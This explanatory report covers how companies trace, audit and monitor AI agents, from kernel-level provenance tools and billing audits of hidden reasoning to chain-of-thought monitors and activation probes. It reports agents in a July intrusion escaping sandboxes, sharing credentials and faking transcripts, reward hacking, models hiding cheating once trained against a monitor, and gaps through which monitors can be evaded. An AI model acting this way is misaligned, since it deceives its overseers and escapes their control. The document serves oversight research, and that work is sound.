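The link disappears if the agent hands the work to a program outside its process tree. If the script schedules the price change for three in the morning, the system's scheduler starts the Python program, so the program does not descend from the agent. It also runs hours after the response. A database server that was running before the agent started causes the same problem, because the server changes the data when the agent sends it a command. The records of a deletion like the one Lemkin suffered could lack the link for this reason.

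### Attaching the link to the file

Two tools from 2026 try to preserve these links by marking the files that an agent writes. Agent-Warden, by Cui and colleagues, first marks the agent's process. A marked process passes its mark to any process it starts and any file it writes. An unrelated program that later reads a marked file also receives the mark.

The researchers tested this with a script that wrote and renamed a file, which a separate program then read. Langfuse, a widely used application-level tracing tool, did not record the later steps because the second program sent it no data. Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain in all 120 runs and slowed its test workloads by 0.2% to 3.5%. Cui and colleagues designed the task to produce this chain, so the result confirms that the rules work but not that they cover what agents usually do.

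Agent-Warden does not record the model's output. AgentLoupe, by Bao and colleagues, combines both ideas by giving each exchange with the model its own label. In one test, an agent installed a scheduled job that would later give an attacker control of the machine. The label stayed with the agent's files, so the tool could trace the later connection back to the original request. In another test, an agent wrote a harmful instruction into a file, and a later session read the file and followed the instruction. AgentLoupe linked the two sessions through the file. OpenAI's staff lacked this kind of link when agents in separate runs left notes for one another, although those notes were on a shared server.

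AgentLoupe slowed the three coding tasks by 4.5%, 8.0% and 7.7%. Bao and colleagues argue, based on AgentSight's design, that it would have missed both attacks, but they did not compare the two tools on those attacks.

Marks can also spread too far. If one agent writes to a shared settings file, every program that reads it may appear to depend on that agent. AgentLoupe limits this by starting a new label for each independent prompt and keeping a reference to the old one. Agent-Warden links a parent process to whatever its child handled, even if the parent never used the child's output. Neither paper measures how often the links are wrong. Agent-Warden also cannot follow data through memory-mapped files, which programs can change without an ordinary write operation. Its file marks disappear when the machine restarts.

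### Remote tools, volume and privacy

Each of these tools monitors only the machine it runs on. If a subagent works on another machine, the company has to install a monitor there too and connect the two sets of records. If the agent uses a remote tool, the kernel can record the connection but not what the tool does next. The company could have monitored Ash's machine perfectly and still not known that the email was in the provider's mailbox.

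AgentSight cannot always capture the model traffic. Programs such as Claude Code contain their own encryption code, which AgentSight has to find before it can attach to it. According to the current documentation for eunomia-bpf's *AgentSight*, eBPF capture does not work for the coding program Cursor. For Cursor, and on Windows and macOS, the tool reads session files that the agents' own software has saved, so it depends on the same kind of record that it was meant to check.

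Filtering by process ancestry keeps the volume of events manageable, but it removes events from the scheduler and database server that may have completed the agent's work. A wider filter would include those events, along with much unrelated activity.

Capturing traffic before encryption also creates a privacy problem. eunomia-bpf warns that the stored data can include prompts, responses, file paths and network addresses, and advises users to treat it as sensitive. It includes much of the text that OpenTelemetry leaves out by default. If a company installs AgentSight to detect data theft, the stored data may itself become a target.

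The monitor needs administrator rights, and it is only as trustworthy as the kernel it runs on. Cui and colleagues assume that the agent has not gained control of the kernel. This assumption is reasonable for an agent with an ordinary account, but some of the agents in the study by Shapira and colleagues had administrator rights. An agent with those rights could stop the monitor or delete its files. Sending events promptly to another machine would at least preserve those recorded before the agent interfered.

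If the kernel is still secure, auditors can use its records to detect false transcripts. In the July 2026 intrusion, some transcripts listed commands that had never run. Comparing those transcripts with a kernel record of the commands that did run could have identified the false entries.

### Working out why an agent acted

Operating-system records can show that a process read a file and then contacted a server, but not whether the agent was following its user's instructions, obeying a hidden prompt or making a mistake. AgentSight collects prompts because they help distinguish these cases, but the explanation is still a second model's interpretation of the evidence.

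Advani asked five models to judge whether customer-service agents had succeeded, and measured how often the models rated a false success as more suspicious than a real one. Guessing would score 0.5. No model scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification, because the models tended to accept confident closing messages as true. A simple classifier trained on the wording of past runs scored 0.83 on tasks not in its training data.

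Removing the agent's prose did not solve the problem. In AppWorld, the judges read only lists of API calls, and the best score for telling false successes from admitted failures was 0.54. They often took a long list of actions as a sign of success. AgentSight's model receives the conversation as well as the events, but a long series of file and process events could mislead it in the same way.

Checking the final state is usually easier than inferring it from a list of actions. A shop can ask the payment company whether a refund reached a customer, and someone can open the mailbox to see whether Ash deleted an email. These checks show whether the agent's report was true, but not why the agent made it.

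### Recording who authorised an action

An auditor also needs to know who an agent was acting for. Suppose the shop's manager and a warehouse worker both ask the same agent to change the price list. The kernel records two changes by the same program under the same account, so the auditor can't tell from these records which change the manager requested.

Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, prove that ordinary logs and traces cannot settle this in general. They call each grant of authority from a person or service to an agent a delegation. Let E be the recorded events, R the causal links between them, a their attributes (such as time and account), and A the assignment of each event to a delegation. If the attributes do not identify the delegation, the investigator sees:

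F(E, R, a, A) = (E, R, a)

A does not appear on the right-hand side, so swapping the two price changes between the manager and the worker leaves the record exactly the same. The paper's six-event example fails because the two assignments it presents as different are identical, but the general proof does not depend on it. The result is close to common sense, since nobody can determine from a log alone a fact that it leaves out. In practice, details such as usernames may narrow the possibilities.

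Trace identifiers are a poor substitute for a record of authority. In Mishra and Sharad's simulations, a typical delegation was spread across 35 unconnected groups of events when agents read from several tools in parallel, and across 55 when they often retried failed steps. In the simulation with subagents, each delegation happened to stay in one trace.

One solution is a gateway between the agents and their tools. The gateway gives each delegation an identifier, ties it to an authenticated person or service, and adds the identifier to every tool call made under that delegation. When an agent delegates part of the work to a subagent, the new delegation records its parent. An auditor can then retrieve everything done under the original delegation, including the subagents' actions. If a call has no identifier, the gateway records its authority as unknown. In a small test, the gateway added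 247 bytes to each event and less than 0.3 milliseconds to at least 95% of calls.

The gateway records only the calls that pass through it. If the coding agent writes a script that contacts the payment company directly, the gateway has no entry for the payment. A kernel monitor on the machine running the script could still record the connection, so the shop could search for connections to the payment company that have no matching gateway entry.

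## What a commercial model's API shows its customers

A company can put a gateway in front of its agents' tools and install monitors on its own machines. If it rents the model from another firm, though, the model runs on that firm's servers, and the company sees only what the API response contains. In late 2026, a response from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google normally includes the model's answer, its tool calls and a count of the tokens used. The reasoning comes back as a summary, in encrypted form, or both.

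### Summaries and encrypted reasoning

OpenAI never returns the original reasoning text. It supplies a summary if the customer asks for one, and may first require the customer's organisation to complete verification. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, any reasoning customers can read is a summary written by a different model, and newer Claude models omit even that by default. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes summaries that are optional and sometimes empty.

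| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable reasoning | A summary, on request | A summary, on request for newer models | An optional summary |
| Encrypted reasoning | Included when OpenAI does not store the response | Included with each block of reasoning | Included with each step of reasoning |
| Token count | A separate figure for reasoning | An output total that includes reasoning | Normally a separate figure for reasoning |

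The customer sends the encrypted copy back with the next request, and the provider decrypts it so that the agent can continue from its earlier reasoning. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna describes looking for a coding agent's reasoning in its session logs and finding a 600-character signature but no text. AgentSight would not reveal the reasoning, because the provider encrypts it separately from the network traffic.

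Customers also cannot reliably get an agent's reasoning by telling it to include that reasoning in its answer. Anthropic warns that several of its newer models may refuse such requests. Some of these models write short progress notes between tool calls, and customers can choose to receive the notes in summarised form. Each note arrives just before the call it introduces, so a monitor could compare the two. But the models can skip these notes, and they write fewer in long chains of tool calls, where a monitor would need them most.

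Reasoning can also disappear when one model takes over from another. OpenAI removes earlier reasoning from the context when a conversation moves to a different model family, and Anthropic drops any reasoning blocks that the new model cannot read. The visible messages remain, so a transcript may look continuous even though the second model never had the first one's reasoning. The field in OpenAI's response that gives the reason for a removal is worth saving.

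Even token counts may be missing. In *Batch Prediction*, a post on Google's developer forum, a customer reports that one Gemini model omitted the count of reasoning tokens when it processed requests in batches. The responses contained encrypted reasoning, so the model had evidently reasoned. Without the count, the customer's software could not track the cost or stop at a set budget.

### Tools and agents that the provider runs

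The shop can log its agents' payments because its own software makes them, but providers run some tools, such as web search, themselves. Anthropic labels these calls `server_tool_use` in the response to distinguish them from calls the customer must carry out. As with other remote tools, the shop would have only the provider's account of what the tool did.

Providers can also combine a lot of model work behind one request. OpenAI's "pro" mode does more work than the standard mode and bills the total tokens used to produce the final answer at the model's usual rate. A customer can't tell from the total whether one model worked for a long time or several worked in parallel, or what messages they exchanged.

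Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* that this problem is bigger for services built from several agents. Customers pay for the messages between agents but usually cannot see them. A provider could inflate the bill by splitting a task into needlessly small parts, letting its agents exchange long messages, or reporting tool calls that never happened. The argument is about incentives and does not show that any provider cheats. Some billing is even less detailed. In 2025 the agent service Manus sold 1,900 credits a month for $19, enough for two or three complex tasks, so customers could learn little about the cost of any one step.

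### A bill for 12,000 reasoning tokens

In this invented example, the shop's order agent makes one model call and gets a 300-token answer. The provider reports 12,000 reasoning tokens and summarizes them in two sentences, stating that the model compared the order with the courier's data. At an invented price of $20 per million output tokens, the reasoning costs 24 cents and the answer costs 0.6 cents.

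| Question | What the shop can establish |
|---|---|
| Does the charge match the reported counts? | Yes, by multiplying the counts by the price |
| Is the answer about 300 tokens long? | Yes, by counting the visible text |
| Did the model generate 12,000 reasoning tokens? | No, because only the provider saw them |
| Did the reasoning contribute to the answer? | No, because the summary leaves out nearly all of it |
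| Did the advertised model do the work? | No, although a drop in quality might raise suspicion |

The ratio of 40 reasoning tokens to each answer token is not suspicious in itself, since Sun and colleagues measured average ratios between 25 and 46 on four of OpenAI's earlier reasoning models. They also trained small neural networks to predict the length of a model's reasoning, but the predictions came within 25% of the true length in only 20% to 29% of cases, depending on the subject. The shop could send the same request again and compare the counts, but a model may reason for longer on one attempt than on another.

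A limit on output tokens gives the shop somewhat more protection. OpenAI's limit includes reasoning tokens, so if the shop had set it to 8,000, a bill for 12,300 would be wrong whatever the model had done. If the limit is low, however, the model may reach it while still reasoning, and the shop then pays for the reasoning without getting an answer.

If all 7,920 of the shop's daily model calls used this much reasoning, it would pay about $1,900 a day for text it cannot read. For an investigation, the missing explanation may matter more than the money. Suppose this was the call in which the order agent reported $440 instead of $40. The summary does not reveal whether the model overlooked the kettle's price or misunderstood the request. Wijk and colleagues could investigate such questions about the July intrusion because OpenAI let them read the agents' reasoning. The shop would have to ask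 its provider for similar access. (Whether the full text would reflect the model's actual computation is a separate question.)

### How CoIn checks a hidden count

*CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for an outside auditor to check a count of reasoning tokens without reading all the reasoning. The provider first commits to a set of tokens, which it cannot change later, and the auditor inspects a sample of them.

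To make the commitment, the provider divides the reasoning into blocks. Using an embedding model that the auditor chooses, it converts each token and each whole block into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents meaning. It joins each token's embedding to its block's embedding to form the token's fingerprint. It then runs each fingerprint through a hash function, which produces a short code that changes if the fingerprint changes. The provider joins the codes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one code is left. The codes form a Merkle tree, and the provider sends the last one, the root, to the auditor.

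The shop's 12,000 tokens would make 47 blocks of up to 256 tokens each. By default, the audit begins with 30% of the blocks and 10% of the tokens in each, or about 360 tokens across 14 blocks. For each sampled token, the provider supplies the fingerprint and the 14 neighbouring codes on the way up to the root. If the auditor can recompute the root from these, the fingerprint was part of the commitment. A provider that had committed to only 4,000 tokens could not supply a fingerprint and codes that pass this check for token 9,000.

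A provider could still pad the reasoning with filler before committing to it. CoIn therefore uses two small classifiers, one to check whether the sampled tokens fit their block and one to check whether the block is relevant to the answer. If the combined scores are too low, the auditor keeps sampling blocks until the audit passes or none remain. CoIn flags the provider only if the blocks run out without a pass, and the customer may then ask to see the original text.

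Sun and colleagues tested CoIn on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, whose full text is available, after adding fabricated tokens. The best average detection rate was 94.7%, when there were three fabricated tokens for every genuine one. On the shop's bill, that would be 9,000 fabricated tokens added to 3,000 genuine ones. When only 10% of the tokens were fabricated, CoIn detected the padding 40.1% of the time. Sun and colleagues argue that a provider gains less from small amounts of padding. That is true of a single bill, but small gains can add up across millions of bills.

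Honest providers can also fail the audit. The classifier that compares blocks with answers misclassified 12% of the genuine samples, although a complete audit gives a provider several chances to pass. When a language model read the genuine blocks that this classifier had rejected, it also judged 36.7% of them irrelevant. Real reasoning includes dead ends, so a relevance check will sometimes mistake it for padding. An honest provider that fails may then have to reveal the text that CoIn was meant to protect.

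CoIn also requires the provider to cooperate and both sides to trust the auditor. The provider chooses what to submit, and the commitment only prevents it from changing the submission later. Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Token Inflation* that any audit has this weakness if the company under audit supplies the evidence, because the company could submit plausible reasoning that the model did not generate for that request. CoIn's detection rates therefore apply to the kinds of padding in its tests, and a provider that designed its submission around the audit might escape detection much more often.

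*Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) proposes an alternative, which is to estimate the length of the reasoning from outside. The provider doesn't have to supply hidden tokens for each audit, but an estimate can only cast doubt on a bill without proving it wrong.

### Audits proposed in 2026

In *IMMACULATE*, Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) try to tie the count to the computation. The provider commits in advance to the model it claims to run, and records data from each run that establish which choices the model made. The auditor sends ordinary-looking requests and, after receiving the answers, asks the provider for a cryptographic proof. Because the same model can give slightly different numerical results on the same hardware, the proof measures how far the run departed from an ideal version of the model, and the auditor looks for departures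 too large to be rounding errors.

Such proofs take a lot of computation, so the auditor requests them for only a few answers. If a provider cheats on 10% of requests, and the test detects 1% of the dishonest answers with no false alarms, about 3,000 audited requests give a 95% chance of catching the provider. In tests, the method added less than 1% to the provider's workload. It assumes that the auditor is honest and that the provider cannot recognise the auditor's requests. It checks the provider's general conduct, so even if the provider passed, the shop would not know whether its own 12,000-token bill was correct.

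*Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) addresses individual bills in agent systems where a broker chooses among providers. The customer signs an authorisation that sets limits on models, calls and spending. Each time one company passes a call to the next, both sign a record of it, and the provider signs a receipt for the tokens. An auditor then matches the calls that providers accepted to the receipts, one to one. This catches a broker that charges twice for one call and leaves out another, even if the total looks right.

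To show that a receipt reflects what the model did, the provider can run the check in protected hardware, or save the data and generate a proof only if someone requests an audit. A version with signed receipts added 54 to 66 milliseconds of processing per request, and the auditor rejected all 1,600 attempts to pass off false records. A correctly authorised and billed run may still contain pointless calls. For example, the shop could confirm that its model produced 12,000 reasoning tokens without knowing whether 2,000 would have been enough.

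These systems need providers to change what they record, but Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, tested from outside. They sent 40 requests to each of 15 third-party services that resold access to GPT models, looked for signs that the visible answers were being made longer than necessary, and flagged seven of the resellers. The method had an average false-alarm rate below 2% in controlled tests, but they caution that the seven results are not conclusive because they could not inspect how the services were set up. The results are not evidence about OpenAI's own billing, and the test does not measure hidden reasoning.

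### Why providers withhold reasoning

Competitors can use a model's reasoning to train their own models, a practice called distillation. As one of its safeguards against this, OpenAI says it removes reasoning when a conversation moves between organisations or model families. For a service with several agents, the hidden messages may also reveal how the provider divides tasks and uses tools.

Providers also withhold raw reasoning for safety. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* gives safety as the reason for showing only summaries of reasoning, and Anthropic says its summaries prevent misuse. Raw reasoning may contain material that a provider would not allow in an answer. Anthropic sometimes encrypts parts of the reasoning on safety grounds and provides no summary of those parts. Sun and colleagues add that raw reasoning can be long, repetitive and wrong,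 and may help people find ways around a model's safeguards.

Sun and colleagues accept most of this. They assume that providers will not publish their models' reasoning, and propose giving a trusted auditor limited access to it. In CoIn, the auditor sees fewer than 4% of the tokens and embeddings of up to 40% of the blocks. When they tried to reconstruct the hidden text from such a sample, they recovered the general meaning but not the wording. Without the wording, copying would be harder, although a provider might consider the general meaning valuable too.

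The METR and Redwood investigation shows that a provider can let an auditor see reasoning it withholds from the public. That investigation followed a major incident, though, and similar access would be hard to arrange for every disputed bill or mistaken refund. For the $440 refund, the auditor would need to read the relevant passage of the reasoning, because the token count would not explain the mistake.

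### Evidence that expires before the audit

An auditor can examine hidden reasoning only if someone has kept it. OpenAI can store a response so that later requests can refer to it, but customers can turn storage off. Customers with a Zero Data Retention contract use the API without stored responses and receive the encrypted reasoning instead. OpenAI's guide to reasoning models does not give a retention period for stored responses, so customers need to check their contracts and OpenAI's data terms before a dispute arises.

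Suppose, for illustration, that the shop's contract lets the provider delete stored responses after 30 days. The shop makes the 12,000-token call on 2 March, and the provider deletes the reasoning on 1 April. The shop receives the invoice that same day but doesn't question it until 10 April. With zero retention, the provider might have nothing to examine even on 2 March. Companies have good reasons to want such contracts, since a provider cannot leak customer data it no longer has, but they also lose evidence.

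The shop can save the encrypted reasoning, along with the token counts, the model's name and the provider's identifier for the response. But only the provider can decrypt the reasoning, and the documentation describes sending it back only for continuing a conversation. Anthropic tells customers not to interpret the field, so its length is not a dependable measure of the reasoning. A customer that wants to use the encrypted copy as evidence would need a contract that requires the provider to keep the key and decrypt the copy for an auditor.

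CoIn would have trouble with zero retention for the same reason. The root is enough to check a fingerprint, but the provider cannot recreate a fingerprint from the root after deleting the reasoning. Du and colleagues write the retention period and the audit deadline into the customer's signed authorisation. If the provider fails to produce the evidence in time, the auditor records the audit as incomplete, so the provider cannot pass by deleting its records.

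## Monitors that read reasoning and internal activations

OpenAI and Anthropic can see much more of their agents' work than customers can because they run the models themselves. They can read the full reasoning text and inspect the activations, the numbers a model computes to produce each word. Both companies have built automated monitors that use this access. The monitors work much faster than human reviewers, but reasoning text leaves out some of what a model does, and the tools for interpreting activations are still immature.

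### OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents

OpenAI began by monitoring the coding agents its own staff use. According to Blockchain News's coverage of the company's March 2026 report, the monitor examines the whole conversation, including the chain of thought, tool calls and outputs. It reviews each interaction within 30 minutes of its end and ranks anything suspicious by severity. Serious cases go to OpenAI's safety oversight and security incident teams. The monitor covered more than 99.9% of traffic, missing only custom or local setups.

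In its first five months, the monitor reviewed tens of millions of runs. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them because staff were testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming. If "tens of millions" means 20 million, about one run in 20,000 produced a moderate alert, and the unmonitored 0.1% could have included up to 20,000 runs, twenty times the number of alerts.

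The monitor also flagged every interaction that employees had reported on their own, and some they had not. Catching the reported interactions is an easy test, because employees report only what they notice, and an agent that can hide something from a monitor could probably hide it from a busy programmer too.

The 30 minutes for review start when the interaction ends, so if an agent works for ten hours and does something harmful after the first hour, the review could come nine and a half hours later. OpenAI has said that a faster monitor might eventually check actions before they happen.

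### Alerts after the Hugging Face incident

In August, OpenAI said it had extended this monitoring to reinforcement learning and to evaluations of its frontier models. The monitors look for signs of deception, cheating, data theft, sabotage, destructive behaviour and attempts to bypass safeguards. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and they can end the experiment. OpenAI is also working on software to stop an evaluation if nobody answers the page.

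OpenAI's 30-minute targets for notifying staff and for ruling out a false alarm start only after the monitor has flagged a concern, so they add to the 30-minute review described in March. If all three periods applied in full, an agent could continue for an hour and a half after the interaction that should have stopped it.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes a monitoring system with several layers. The lowest layer uses activation probes, small classifiers that check a model's internal numbers as it writes. The next layers are a model that reviews the activity, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation. People respond to the cases that remain. OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

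An invented example shows why a company might use layers. Suppose its agents take a million actions a day, ten of them harmful.

| Layer | Harmful actions still flagged | Harmless actions still flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 9 of 10 | About 10,000 |
| Reviewing model | 8 | About 100 |
| Investigating agent | 7 | About 10 |

The company's staff receive about 17 alerts, which they can examine properly, but they could never examine all 10,009 from the probe. Each of the three layers has also cleared one harmful action, and the staff can't find out about these unless someone checks a sample of the cleared actions.

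Rein and Kaufman (2026) spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal agent monitoring system as it stood on 21 July and found several previously unknown weaknesses (*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*). In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) propose that outside evaluators working inside a company should regularly test its claims about monitoring. The company would have to show, among other things, that its monitors cover every internal setting, would detect a rogue deployment, and are trustworthy.

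That last claim needs testing because developers often build monitors from their own internal models, so a monitor may share the blind spots of the agents it monitors. In the July investigation, for example, the AI analysts tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents whose transcripts they summarised.

### Would the current monitor have stopped the July breach?

OpenAI says that its current chain-of-thought monitor, had it been running, would have paged the security team "more than a day before" the breach. If the breach is dated from when agents first obtained internal data, the page would have come before 04:38 UTC on 10 July. By then agents had set up a message board, reached the internet and gained full control of the machine hosting one of their sandboxes. OpenAI does not say which of these would have triggered the page, but each was a good reason for one.

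If responders had been paged at that time and met the 30-minute limit, they could have paused the runs before agents found the 14 Hugging Face credentials they shared on the board. The agents did not find those credentials until 09:41 on 10 July, at least five hours after the page would have gone out.

This is still a judgement made with hindsight. Henry (2026) points out in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that the monitoring was not running in July, so the breach doesn't show that such monitoring fails. Nor does it show that the monitoring works, because OpenAI expanded the system after studying what these agents had done.

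The claim also comes without a false-alarm rate. ExploitGym agents routinely write about breaking into software because the test requires it. A monitor that paged someone about every such run would also have caught the July agents, but the people on call would soon have stopped taking its alerts seriously. A better test would use incidents that the monitor's builders had not seen and count its false alarms on ordinary hacking evaluations.

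### How much a chain of thought reveals

The July agents did write plainly about some of their worst behaviour, and OpenAI found them "highly explicit" in their reasoning about trying to deceive the automated scorer. OpenAI also searched the reasoning from earlier training runs and found cheating that the training process had rewarded. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to write files into the environment where the original was stored, got access to the original and copied it into its answer. The scorer gave the answer full credit because it was correct.

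In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI measured how much reading a model's reasoning helps a monitor catch cheating. They studied a reasoning model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, for instance by making a program exit before the tests could fail. GPT-4o, a weaker model, caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the reasoning and 60% when it saw only the actions.

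They then tried penalising the agent during training whenever the monitor found signs of cheating in its reasoning. With a strong penalty, the agent kept cheating but stopped writing about it. A company that trains its models against a reasoning monitor may therefore destroy the evidence the monitor relies on. OpenAI's plans after the July incident include more use of reward models that discourage misaligned behaviour in training. How far anyone can trust the reasoning text afterwards depends heavily on whether those reward models read it.

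### Anthropic's experiments with hints

Anthropic tested whether models mention what influenced their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. One hint was a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option, and another was a statement that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer.

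When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, so the researchers checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned it. Claude's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1's 39%. For the hint about unauthorised access, the figures were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Claude's reasoning was longer on average when it left out the hint (2,064 tokens) than when it mentioned it (1,439), so brevity does not explain the omissions.

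In another experiment, the researchers trained models in six environments where a hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned a reward. The models learned to use the hints in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six environments they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

If an agent mentions a bad habit in 25% of its runs, an auditor who reads 20 independent runs has a 99.7% chance of seeing at least one mention (1 − 0.75²⁰), but a monitor that must decide whether to stop a particular run would miss the habit three times out of four. At a 2% mention rate, even the auditor would have only a one-in-three chance with 20 runs.

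### Measuring monitorability

OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures how well a second model can predict something about an agent's behaviour from its reasoning. Its 13 evaluations span 24 environments and fall into three groups. One group changes one thing in the task, such as adding a hint, and tests whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the answer. Another tests whether the monitor can work out which method the agent used. The third tests whether it can tell if the result has some property, such as being a cheat.

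The main score multiplies two rates:

score = (share of real cases flagged) × (share of harmless cases cleared)

A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it catches every real case but clears no harmless ones. A monitor that catches 90% of real cases and clears 80% of harmless ones scores 0.72. This scoring is stricter than the comparison with employees' reports, which counted only what the monitor caught.

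Guan and colleagues found that monitors did much better when they could read an agent's reasoning than when they saw only its actions and answers, and that longer reasoning usually helped. A smaller model reasoning for longer could be easier to monitor than a larger one of similar ability reasoning briefly. A developer who chose the smaller model would pay for extra computation, which the paper calls a "monitorability tax". Asking an agent a follow-up question and giving the monitor the new reasoning also helped.

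### Why the text can be useful but incomplete

These results are consistent with each other, given how a model uses its reasoning text. A model has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited amount of step-by-step computation before producing the next token. To solve a problem that needs more steps, it writes down intermediate results and reads them back. For such problems, the text is part of the computation, so a monitor that reads the text sees some of that computation.

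A model can use a simple hint without writing anything down. For example, it can notice that a professor favours option B and choose B within a single pass through its layers. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR tested whether this explains why models may not mention such hints in their reasoning. It replaced the simple hints with clues that the models had to work out, and the models then nearly always wrote about using them.

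A monitor that reads reasoning should do best on conduct that requires planning. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had to compare exploits and coordinate with others over many hours, and much of this appeared in their transcripts. An agent that copied $440 from the wrong line of an order could do so without reasoning about it. Most everyday mistakes are like the copying error, which is a problem for a company that hopes to explain them from reasoning text.

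The boundary also moves as models improve, because they can do more in one pass. In 2025, Guan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning at the scale they studied did not substantially reduce monitorability. But Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. He also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. There is little reason to doubt these two findings, since each comes from the company that built the model and would prefer the opposite result.

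### Classifying activations with a probe

Activations offer a way to monitor thinking that never reaches the text. At each layer, a model represents the text so far as long lists of numbers. A probe is a small classifier trained on those numbers. A developer collects runs in which the model cheated and runs in which it did not, records the activations from both, and finds weights that separate them. The simplest kind of probe calculates:

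p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of learned weights, b is a constant, and p is the estimated probability of cheating. Suppose a model has only three activations, h = (2, −1, 0.5), and the weights are w = (1.5, 0.4, −1). Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives 2.1. With b = −1, the total is 1.1 and p is about 75%.

Real models have thousands of activations per layer, but the sum still takes very little computation compared with running the model, which has already computed h. A company can therefore run a probe on every token when a second language model would be too expensive. The score is also ready before the agent's tool call runs. In the refund example, a probe could in principle raise a flag within the six seconds between the decision and the payment.

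Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, the practice of earning a high score without doing the task as intended. The company, which sells interpretability tools, built probes to detect the signal in real time. The probes show that activations differ between cheating and honest work. That difference could exist without anything like a person's awareness of cheating, so it does not establish that models "know" they are cheating, as the title claims.

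A probe also depends on its training examples. One trained on programming tests may react to features of those tests and fail when an agent cheats on a spreadsheet. Longer runs also produce more false alarms. If a probe wrongly flags one token in 100,000, a run of a million tokens produces about ten false alarms, so the developer has to combine scores over many tokens or pass the flags to a slower reviewer.

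### Translating activations into text

A probe answers one question chosen in advance. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed a method at Anthropic that needs no such question. It uses two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to recreate the original numbers:

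activation → description → reconstructed activation

Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original activation. The reconstructor can't recover much from a vague description, so the verbalizer learns to include more of the activation's information. The researchers applied this method to three Claude models and found that the descriptions grew more informative as training went on.

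They also used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In some cases, the descriptions indicated that the model was treating its situation as a test, although its output did not mention this. A model that detects a test may behave better there than elsewhere, and a monitor could not find the reason in its actions or reasoning text. On a separate benchmark, AI agents had to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, and those with this tool did better than those using other methods.

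The weakness is that training checks only whether the reconstructor can use a description, not whether it is true. The two models could converge on wording that carries the right information between them but misleads a person. The verbalizer is also a language model, so it can write fluent sentences that are wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore confirmed their findings about Opus 4.6 with independent methods.

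One such alternative is the Jacobian lens, also from Anthropic. It estimates how small changes in a layer's activations would affect the model's later output, and uses the average effect to list the concepts present at that layer. The average gives equal weight to many positions in the text, although some contribute mostly noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that sorts activations into clusters, makes a separate estimate for each cluster and largely discards the poor ones. It more reliably revealed the intermediate facts a model used to reach an answer than the original did, though they present this as early work.

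Lindsey said on 3 December 2026 that tools that translate activations into text now support monitors Anthropic runs in production, but that the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be the primary defence. The tools are becoming more important because reasoning text reveals less than it used to, which Lindsey gives as a reason to develop and deploy them faster. Anthropic has also used interpretability to investigate what drove its models' decisions in incidents where they attacked real systems.

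### Activations as evidence after an incident

Investigators cannot count on finding stored activations, because they take up so much space. A hypothetical model with 80 layers and 8,000 numbers per layer, stored at two bytes each, would need 1.28 megabytes per token. A million-token transcript takes up a few megabytes as text, but its activations would take up about 1.3 terabytes. A company could instead keep only the probe scores, which are tiny, or the activations around a flagged action.

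Investigators can recompute a model's internal activations by feeding a saved transcript back into the same model, which then repeats nearly the same calculations. This requires a complete transcript and the exact version of the model, so deleting an old version can remove the means of explaining what its agents did.

No one seems to have examined the model's internal activations for the July intrusion. Henry searched both reports on the agents' behaviour and found that neither contains the word "activation". OpenAI says that by the time of the outside investigation, even its own researchers could not run the prototype. Henry concludes that the model's internals could have been read but weren't, which may overestimate the available tools. He quotes Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques struggle with complex environments and long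 chains of thought, and the July runs had both.

### Harmless transcripts that add up to harm

Every monitor described so far could read each agent correctly and still miss what a group of agents is doing. Suppose the online shop lets an agent refund up to $100 without human approval. A customer returns one $90 toaster but asks for the refund in six separate conversations. The order system is slow to update, so six agents each find a valid return and pay $90.

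| What the monitor reads | What it finds |
|---|---|
| Any one transcript | A valid return and a $90 refund, within the limit |
| Any one agent's activations | Probably nothing, since the agent is doing its job |
| All refunds, grouped by order number | Six refunds for one toaster, $540 in total |

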